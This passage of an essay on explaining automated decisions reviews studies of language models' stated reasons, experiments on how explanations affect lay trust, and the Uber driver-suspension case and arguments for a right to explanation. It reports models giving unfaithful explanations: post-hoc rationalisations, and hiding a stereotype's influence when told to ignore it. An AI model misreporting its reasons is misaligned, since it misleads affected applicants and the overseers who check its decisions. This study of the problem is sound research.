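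After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the first row is statistically significant, and even there the two sentences had the same effect in more than nine questions out of ten. The most reliable finding was that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Merely editing a close rival's profile can therefore change the decision. Without an irrelevant sentence for comparison, a researcher could attribute to the stated reason an effect that any edit would have had.

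The models were small, with public weights and at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The two kinds of sentence also differed in how naturally they fitted the text. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. In an early trial, about 32 per cent of the specific rejections described a fact as missing when it was already in the profile, an error that an applicant could easily spot.

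The opposite test is to remove a reason and see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name five clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions changed correct answers less often (21.2 per cent) than wrong ones (39.8 per cent), which the researchers interpret as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

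A less worrying explanation is that the cited concepts overlap. If several symptoms point to the same disease, deleting one won't change the diagnosis, even if the model used them all. Easy questions probably contain more overlapping clues, which would explain why they had the lowest scores. The study therefore shows that most of the cited concepts were unnecessary by themselves, but not that the models ignored them. It is harder to explain the differences between models this way. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but on average shared less than 9 per cent of their cited concepts. If two models reject the same applicant, an employer can't assume they did so for the same reason.

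### Making the decision fit the explanation

Most of this research tests whether an explanation matches the decision, but *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) changes the decision to match the explanation. The paper distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. Its method deals with incomplete explanations. A second model lists the facts in the question, deletes every fact that the explanation did not cite as a reason, and gives the shortened question to the first model in a new conversation. The new answer replaces the old one. In the nurse example, the explanations never cite the candidates' sex as a reason, so the model has to choose again without knowing it.

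The method worked very well on planted hints. The correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The gains were smaller on 100 of Turpin's stereotype questions. The smallest was from 0.78 to 0.79 and the largest from 0.62 to 0.82, and the margins of error overlapped.

Telling the models to ignore the hints made them less likely to acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. The rates of acknowledgement fell from 22.5 and 12 per cent to 1.9 per cent and zero. Matton and colleagues also found that asking models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so. An employer who adds "ignore the applicant's sex" to the instructions may therefore reduce mentions of sex in the explanations more than the influence of sex on the decisions.

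Deleting the information is safer, but it is difficult with a CV. If the bookkeeper's rejection mentions only payroll, a program that deletes everything else would also delete the applicant's qualifications. The employer would first need the model to list everything it had considered. Even then, a deleted fact can sometimes be inferred from the rest of the CV. For example, removing the words "career break" may leave a two-year gap between jobs. The method also doesn't prevent unsound explanations, so the model could still give payroll as its reason when payroll had no effect.

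### The dispute over what the tests measure

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that altering the input is an unsuitable way to test a model's explanations of its own answers. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and an edit as trivial as removing a comma can change the result. Models may also fill in missing information from general knowledge, and sometimes still label a text positive or negative after every word expressing a feeling has been deleted. The researchers also doubt that models have any access to the processes that produce their answers.

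Repetition and comparison can largely meet the first two objections. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question, Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the error was due to chance, and Rastogi used irrelevant sentences to measure the effect of editing alone. The objection about general knowledge is harder to answer. If a model rejects the bookkeeper even after payroll experience appears on the CV, the explanation may have been false, or the model may have relied on a second reason once the first was gone. The advantage that models had in explaining themselves is weak evidence that they have some self-access.

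Herrewijnen and colleagues propose focusing more on whether self-explanations help people make good decisions and act on them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also treats usefulness as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility. On this view, a recruiter should read the model's paragraph as an argument to check, not as a report of how the model decided. The paper does not propose replacing faithfulness with usefulness, and warns that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

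I think this is good advice for the recruiter but much less help to the applicant. The recruiter still has to decide, and "no payroll experience" is a helpful suggestion if it is true and relevant, wherever it came from. The applicant is asking about a decision that somebody has already made. If the real cause was a career break, an explanation about payroll could lead them to take a payroll course that won't get them an interview, and keep them from complaining that the break was held against them.

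### What the employer could tell the applicant

The employer can run its own test before replying. Suppose the bookkeeper's CV includes a two-year break to care for a child, which the model's explanation didn't mention. The employer prepares four versions of the CV and submits each 100 times. The results below are invented.

| Version of the CV | Recommendations to interview |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
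| Payroll experience added | 26 |
| Career break removed | 72 |
| Both changes | 80 |

A rise from 20 to 26 could easily be chance, but a rise from 20 to 72 could not. The explanation was both incomplete and unsound, at least for this applicant. To be thorough, the employer should also add something irrelevant to the CV and check that the result stays near 20. After that, it could honestly write:

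> We used a language model to review your application, and it recommended that we not interview you. It gave your lack of payroll experience as the reason. We tested this by changing your CV and running the model again. Adding payroll experience made little difference to whether it recommended an interview, but removing your career break made the model much more likely to recommend one. We do not think a career break is a good reason to reject a bookkeeper, so we have set the recommendation aside. Our hiring manager will now review your application without it.

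If adding payroll experience had raised the figure to 70 and removing the break had changed nothing, the employer could have given payroll experience as a reason that affected the recommendation. But it could not have ruled out other reasons, because the test covers only the facts somebody thought to change. A CV may contain dozens of facts, and some may matter only in combination.

Unless the employer tests whether the stated reason affected the decision, it knows only that the model produced a rejection and a sentence about payroll. It should not then tell the applicant, "We rejected you because you have no payroll experience." In the European Union, the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" when a decision is fully automated, and copying the model's sentence into a letter would be a risky way to provide one.

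If the job really requires payroll experience, and the same requirement applies to everyone, a hiring manager can read the CV, confirm that the experience is missing, and reject the applicant for that reason. People also misreport their own reasons, so the manager's explanation may not be faithful. But the manager has to answer for the decision, and the applicant can ask whether the advertisement mentioned payroll and whether the employer interviewed anyone else without payroll experience.

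## Experiments on lay readers: whether reasons inform or only reassure

An employer can make a rejection letter accurate by testing the model's stated reason, but the letter helps only if the applicant learns something from it. Experiments on readers suggest that an explanation can make people trust a decision more without making them better at judging it.

### Fewer appeals against court rulings

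In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study of 859 UK adults. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

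| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them. The process explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation, although knowing how a system works in general does little to help people judge the ruling in their own case. A process explanation could give people a good reason not to appeal if it included evidence that the system rarely makes mistakes, but feeling respected is not evidence that mistakes are rare.

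Whether fewer appeals is a good result depends on who stops appealing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings and 20 of them are wrong.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| One that only reassures | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| One that informs | 16 | 20 | 36 |

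Both explanations reduce appeals, but the reassuring one raises the number of wrong rulings left unchallenged from 8 to 11, while the informative one lowers it to 4. A study that measures only the overall intention to appeal cannot distinguish between them. Courts may also be content with either, since both reduce their workload. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) describes a similar conflict in medical apps, where explanations are meant to win enough trust for users to follow the advice, but users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

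Studies of perceived fairness have the same limitation. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, making an AI judge's rulings easier to interpret narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 people about the allocation of refugees, childcare places and university places, and found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe that people take automated systems to embody the values of the institutions that use them. A fairness rating may therefore partly reflect what someone thinks of the court.

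*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments in the UK. In one, each person saw a single style of explanation throughout, and in the other, people saw several. Style affected judgements of justice mainly when people could compare several styles. It may therefore matter less than designers hope, since a refused applicant usually gets only one letter.

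All these participants judged imagined cases, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Explanations with no content

Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by comparing it with an explanation that has none. In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library copier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without hearing a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researcher's reason was having to make copies, which added no information to the request. People were less willing to accept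 an empty reason when the request was larger.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned what the app calculated from those details and how certain it was.

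| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On most of the other questions about trust, the empty and real explanations had the same median. But the groups were very small, and everyone had a background in IT. The empty explanations were not completely empty either, because one claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

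A larger experiment measured what people learned as well as how they felt. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct age. One group of 63 also got an empty explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. Another 63 got an informative one, for instance that this person will live long and should therefore wait for larger monthly payments. Everyone then faced ten new cases without help.

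In the new cases, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between informative explanations and none was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the program, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown this difference in accuracy. Because the program was always right in this experiment, the result shows that people can learn a rule from reasons, but not that reasons help them catch the program's mistakes.

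Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who read plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI less often, and participants tended to trust their own intuition. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), by contrast, 162 people worked with an unreliable system on a task whose answers were hard to check, and potentially misleading explanations increased their trust. The results may differ because most people have opinions about pop songs. A refused borrower is more like the people in the second experiment, because they have no independent way to estimate the risk of default.

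### Visible formulas and large mistakes

One argument for readable models is the hope that people will notice bad reasoning when they can see it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups used a model with either two features or eight, and either saw its formula or did not. A fifth group had no model. For ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in those groups' answers came from how the researchers presented it. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice any more closely than people who had the eight-feature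 model without its formula. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how odd this combination was, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could therefore see the cause of the error, but they corrected the prediction less than those who did not see it. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates and people who saw the formula made the worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced similar results.

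The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers think the formula had given people so much to read that they overlooked the strange combination of rooms. A lender could use both remedies by asking applicants to check their recorded income and payments before showing them the score, and pointing out any unusual entry.

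*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex. Explanations of why the agent chose one option instead of another produced more trust than full ones, and that trust was warranted, but readers did not consistently prefer them.

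### Accepting advice that is wrong

Many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it improved their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

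Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. A language model can similarly write a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

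On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But the averages conceal a change. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews, so a person's overall accuracy was

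0.84 × R + 0.16 × W

where R is the person's accuracy when the AI was right and W is their accuracy when it was wrong. If an explanation raises R by one percentage point, W can fall by more than five points without lowering the total. Explanations did tend to help when the AI was right, and on beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

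The researchers tried to reduce this over-reliance by also showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, among participants judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of those shown explanations chosen or written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

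The risk is greater when a language model writes the explanation, because it can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that AI systems that give deceptive explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. A well-written argument for a bad rejection may mislead a recruiter in a similar way, even if nobody designed the model to deceive.

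Explanations may work better when they address a particular kind of mistake. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without expertise decided whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about fairness. The cases varied in the prisoner's sex, ethnicity and reoffending, and in the AI's advice. The study reports that the information made decisions fairer. This is encouraging for people who suspect discrimination, but fairer treatment of groups doesn't show that participants could recognise when a particular recommendation was wrong.

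### The same refusal as a table and as prose

In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) tested whether people understand a neural network's decision to refuse credit better when sentences replace the figures. Sixteen people saw LIME's output as a table of nine features, each with a number such as −0.4091315961509456. Another 23 read the same information in computer-generated sentences that grouped the features into major and minor influences.

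| Question | Table | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| How well do you understand the decision? (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Would you trust a decision that came with this explanation? (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 |
| Which feature mattered most? (share correct) | 81% | 91% |
| Which features counted in favour of credit? (share correct) | 90% | 64% |
| Which features counted against it? (share correct) | 93% | 83% |
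| Was the decision close? (1 to 5, where 1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 |

Three of the differences are statistically significant. People who read prose felt they understood the decision better, and they were better at recognising that it was not close, but they were worse at identifying which features had counted in the applicant's favour. They had an advantage in judging whether the decision was close because the prose stated that the influences were 81 per cent for refusal and 19 per cent for approval, whereas readers of the table had to add up the figures. The experiment was small, most participants were men with degrees, and it used only one decision, so it doesn't settle which format is better. It does show that people can feel better informed without answering more questions correctly.

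The refusal was also a mistake, since Forrest and colleagues had deliberately picked an applicant whom the network refused but whom the original records classed as a good risk. Both groups still gave high ratings for trust. In both explanations, a history of delayed payments had counted slightly in favour of giving credit, which might have made a reader suspicious. The researchers did not ask participants whether this made sense. They suggest that a better question would be whether the applicant should challenge the decision.

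### What a good test would measure

A test built around that question would need both correct and incorrect decisions. Readers who challenge everything would catch every mistake, so the useful measure is

share of wrong decisions challenged − share of correct decisions challenged

In the invented court example, people given no explanation appeal against 60 per cent of both kinds of ruling, so this difference is zero. It is also zero with the reassuring explanation. With the informative explanation, it is 80 − 25, or 55 percentage points.

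To test whether explanations help people notice mistakes, an experiment must let participants find the mistakes themselves. In Schuessler and Weiß's *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), a pilot study with 15 respondents, average trust was 2.17 out of 5 when an explanation supported a wrong label for a photograph and 3.89 when it supported a correct one. But the researchers had already marked which labels were wrong, so the ratings do not show that the explanations exposed the errors.

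A test of letters about the two-feature loan could set readers three kinds of task.

| Ability | Task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error | Compare the letter with a bank statement that shows both "missed" payments arriving on time | Challenge the refusal |
| Predicting a nearby decision | Say what would happen to someone with a high income and the same missed payments | Refusal, with a score of 50 |
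| Choosing an effective response | Choose between a better-paid job and a year of punctual payments, when the lender counts only the last twelve months | A year of punctual payments |

Some readers should get a statement that confirms the missed payments, so that a challenge is not always the right answer. Researchers have used other language models to test whether explanations help predict decisions on similar cases, but a machine may follow a paragraph that an applicant finds confusing. One group should receive a letter that gives no real reasons, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, because researchers who compare only against people who got no letter cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of receiving a reply. Paying people for correct answers, as Bansal and colleagues and Shymanski and colleagues did, would give them a reason to read carefully.

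Researchers can still ask whether people felt respected. Whether trust has moral value of its own is a separate question. But if a letter raises satisfaction and leaves all three abilities unchanged, the lender should rewrite it. The lender could start by removing minor factors, since Forrest and colleagues thought their prose had overloaded readers by mentioning every feature.

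## Drivers removed by an automated system: why people may be owed reasons

Some Uber drivers in Europe lost access to the company's app, and with it their income, because of automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had not told the drivers enough about these decisions, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. The GDPR legally required Uber to explain, but philosophers disagree about whether people also have a moral right to be given reasons, one that such laws ought to protect.

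### What happened to the drivers

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from October 2026, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the block could become permanent. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that suspected fraud included taking detours to raise fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group.

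The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and had not given drivers enough information about those decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said Uber had blocked accounts without warning: "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

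Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated a permanent removal and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. When The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) appeared in August, the regulator had not published how many drivers the automated suspensions had affected. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

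### What drivers learned by going to court

Another group of drivers had already sued Uber and a competitor, Ola, in Amsterdam. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that some of them wanted their data to prove that they were employees, which partly depended on the extent to which software managed their work. Reasons can therefore be useful to people who have no single decision to overturn.

One of the cases concerned four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told all four that its decision was final, but its messages described the alleged behaviour to only one of them. In court, it explained that software had checked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two employees had then made each decision.

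The lower court had accepted that these employees provided real human review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of the three drivers who had received no details. It found that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the outcome, or that anyone had contacted the drivers to hear their side. The driver who had received details lost because Uber had interviewed that person before the removal.

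The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber could not withhold everything as trade secrets. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), calls the rulings a partial victory because the court applied the right only to fully automated decisions, although software can also be crucial when a person makes the final choice.

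Six months later, two of the drivers still had no proper explanation. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported them, reports that Uber had supplied more information about the human review but none about the automated part. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day. Uber still argued that it had to protect its security and trade secrets, and the judge suggested that the company might be deliberately protecting its business model.

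### The interest in informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives a moral argument for what the drivers wanted. It starts from people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand how an institution treats them and use that understanding to look after their own interests. Vredenburgh compares people facing opaque algorithms to Josef K., who in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* never learns why the authorities have arrested him. Because he doesn't know the rules, he could not have avoided arrest by following them, and he cannot appeal effectively.

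This interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, where some people have power over others who cannot easily leave. A driver who has borrowed money to buy a car for the job cannot leave Uber as easily as a customer can change supermarkets, even if, as Uber might reply, nobody has to drive for it. The argument is weaker when leaving is easier, so it applies more strongly to someone who depends on Uber for a living than to someone who drives on occasional weekends.

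Vredenburgh then argues that people need two kinds of explanation to advocate for themselves. A rule-based causal explanation tells them which rules the institution used and how those rules led to the outcome. A rule-based normative explanation tells them what is supposed to justify the rules. A platform could put both into a short message, such as this invented one:

> We suspended your account because three of your trips last week were more than 30 per cent longer than the recommended route. We suspend drivers after three such trips in a week because passengers pay by distance, and an unnecessary detour makes them pay too much.

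A driver who had to go around a closed bridge can use both the distances and the stated purpose in the message. The trips broke the rule, but the detours were necessary, so the rule's purpose does not support the suspension. If the message gave only the distances, the driver could check them but would have less to say about why the rule should not apply. The stated purpose is closer to a justification of the system than of this suspension, so the driver can accept the rule in general and still argue against applying it here.

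An important interest does not create a right if protecting it would burden other people too much. Vredenburgh argues that the burden here is tolerable. Uber told the Amsterdam court that information about its fraud checks would help drivers evade them and help competitors copy them. Disclosure could do real harm, because a driver who knows about the 30 per cent limit can make every trip 29 per cent longer. However, the platform could name the three trips and explain the rule's purpose without revealing the limit.

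Staff time is probably a smaller problem than it seems, at least for the most serious decisions. If explaining each of the 126 removals for low ratings in 2021 took two hours, the work would take 252 hours, or less than seven weeks for one full-time employee. Uber cited the small number of removals as a reason to reduce the fine, but it also means that explaining each one would have taken little staff time. Explaining every brief suspension for suspected fraud might take far more.

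### Consent, agency and proper consideration

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions from different starting points, and the differences affect who has the right. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) starts from informed consent. When people accept a company's terms, neither they nor the company can fully predict how a learned system will use their data, so their consent is incomplete unless they have good reason to trust the company with uses nobody could foresee. Kim and Routledge argue that a company gives them that reason by being ready to explain itself afterwards, because this shows that it accepts responsibility for what happens.

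They distinguish two rights to an explanation. Someone harmed or wronged by a decision can demand a remedial explanation, which helps identify what the company must put right and is part of any genuine apology. People who have not been harmed can still ask for an updating explanation of how the company has used their data, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it. Drivers need the second right too, because they may not know whether Uber has wronged them until they learn why it blocked them.

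Kim and Routledge discuss a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. That reply gave her no reason to believe the decision was lawful. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the card's lack of transparency.

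Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation does not need consent. Tax offices and police forces usually don't need it. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in those cases, because people cannot opt out, so the two arguments compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argue that people have a general moral right to an explanation when they do not understand a decision that significantly affects their core deliberative agency. Deliberative agency is roughly a person's ability to reason about how to live and to act accordingly. The right probably covers a driver who loses a main source of income, but not one who gets slightly less convenient trips. On their view, it makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a driver removed without a reason has the same complaint in either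 case.

David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe proper consideration, not just an explanation, to the people they make decisions about. This duty governs both how they form beliefs about a person and how they act on those beliefs. A reviewer who cannot tell why the software flagged a driver may be unable to judge whether the flag reflects anything relevant. The reviewer may then fail to consider the driver properly, even if the driver never asks for a reason, and a well-written letter afterwards would not fix that. The Amsterdam court's concern about symbolic review is closer to this argument than to one about what the letter should say, although an interview does not prove proper consideration either.

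### Whether an opaque system has reasons to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that opaque systems can provide the right kind. A useful explanation identifies a factor that made a difference to the decision and sometimes the reason that factor counted. For example, if an applicant was refused because of a short loan history, they may need to know whether the lender treats loan history as evidence of responsible borrowing or merely as a sign of wealth.

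According to Taylor, it may be impossible to get that information from an automated system. It can be hard to find out which factors made a difference in a complicated model, and the model has no reasons for using them. The company that uses the model may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

Secrecy is a weak objection to a right to explanation, because such a right is meant to overcome secrecy. Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, so the company could at least have told the drivers which rules had applied to them. The case against the right is much stronger when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose. Suppose a model finds that drivers who often change phones commit more fraud. The company can say it uses the model because the model predicts fraud, but it has no further reason for counting phone changes. A driver who has dropped two phones this year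 can say so but, unlike the driver at the closed bridge, has no stated purpose to appeal to.

Taylor is right that nobody can explain a reason that does not exist. A defender of the right can accept this and conclude that a platform should not remove anyone because of such a pattern alone. It could use the pattern to choose which trips to investigate, then base its decision on the findings. The platform would lose some speed, and perhaps some accuracy, but the driver would get a reason that somebody can defend. Taylor concludes instead that opaque systems should be judged by their outcomes.

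### What institutions can afford and drivers can use

Taylor also warns that a right to explanation would subject organisations to far more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever faced. The case for such a right therefore has to be very strong, though this doesn't prove that the right doesn't exist. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further and argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because such a right would demand more than institutions can or should supply.

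An invented example shows why a well-meaning institution might choose not to explain its decisions. A platform wrongly suspends 100 drivers a year and can afford either to write explanations or to have investigators recheck every suspension. Explanations would help 50 of those drivers clear their names, while investigators would clear 80. If all that matters is correcting mistakes, the platform should hire the investigators instead of explaining its decisions to drivers.

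But investigators may never find out about a closed bridge unless the driver mentions it, and the driver may not think to mention it without knowing that the detours were the problem. A short explanation could therefore make the investigators more effective. Without one, the 20 drivers whom the investigators failed to clear would also have no way to help themselves. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is convincing against a demand for a full account of every automated decision, such as which passenger the app offers to which driver, but much less convincing against giving a few sentences of explanation to someone about to lose a job.

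Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo raise a different problem, which is that lay people lack the statistical knowledge to use the explanations they would receive. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers are fraudulent, and that its software catches 90 per cent of fraudulent drivers and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of honest ones. The software would flag 90 fraudulent drivers and 198 honest ones, so most of the flagged drivers would be honest. The platform could truthfully tell a suspended driver those two percentages, and many people would conclude from them that the accusation is almost certainly right.

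| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest drivers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All drivers | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 drivers the software flags, 198 are honest, so a flag alone is wrong more than two times out of three. A driver who doesn't know how to do this calculation might read two accurate percentages and give up a good case.

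The platform could avoid much of this problem by instead telling drivers, "Of every 288 drivers our software flags, 198 have done nothing wrong." To do that, it would have to estimate how common fraud is, and it would have an obvious motive not to send that sentence. Some reasons need no statistics. A driver told that the problem was a trip on Tuesday evening can remember that the bridge was closed.

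People can also get help. A union supported the drivers in Amsterdam, and a human rights group submitted the French drivers' complaint. An explanation that one driver cannot assess may still be useful to a representative who can compare it with explanations sent to hundreds of others. Grote and Paulo's objection is therefore a good reason to make explanations clearer and to fund representatives, but a weak reason to tell drivers nothing. The problem they raise is still serious for drivers who have no one to help them.

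### Whether people are any more transparent

Taylor's comparison with bank managers suggests that critics may expect too much of algorithms. In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people would often be a double standard. Human decision-makers are opaque too, since nobody can trace a decision through a manager's brain and people are often unaware of what influences them. Yet organisations accept ordinary reasons from managers, judges and officials without asking how their brains produced the decision.

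Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* develops the argument by treating people, like deep neural networks, as systems too complicated for anyone to follow their workings. People usually explain each other's actions through beliefs and desires. They might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because the judge wanted to help with rehabilitation and believed the offender was remorseful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance and applies it to machines as well. It is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by treating it as a player who wants to win than by studying its circuits.

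Zerilli argues that an explanation of this kind is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also tracks what the system does. On this view, a platform could tell a driver, "The system treated your detours as an attempt to overcharge." If that explanation tracks the system's behaviour, the system should treat similar detours by other drivers the same way.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a complete account of the computation could justify a decision. But it does not excuse what Uber told the three drivers in Amsterdam, because an employer who dismissed someone for fraud without saying what they had done would not meet the ordinary standards people apply to each other.

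### People who explained choices they had not made

The strongest evidence that people can misreport their own reasons comes from experiments on confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's behaviour. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the researcher handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three times per person, the researcher used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

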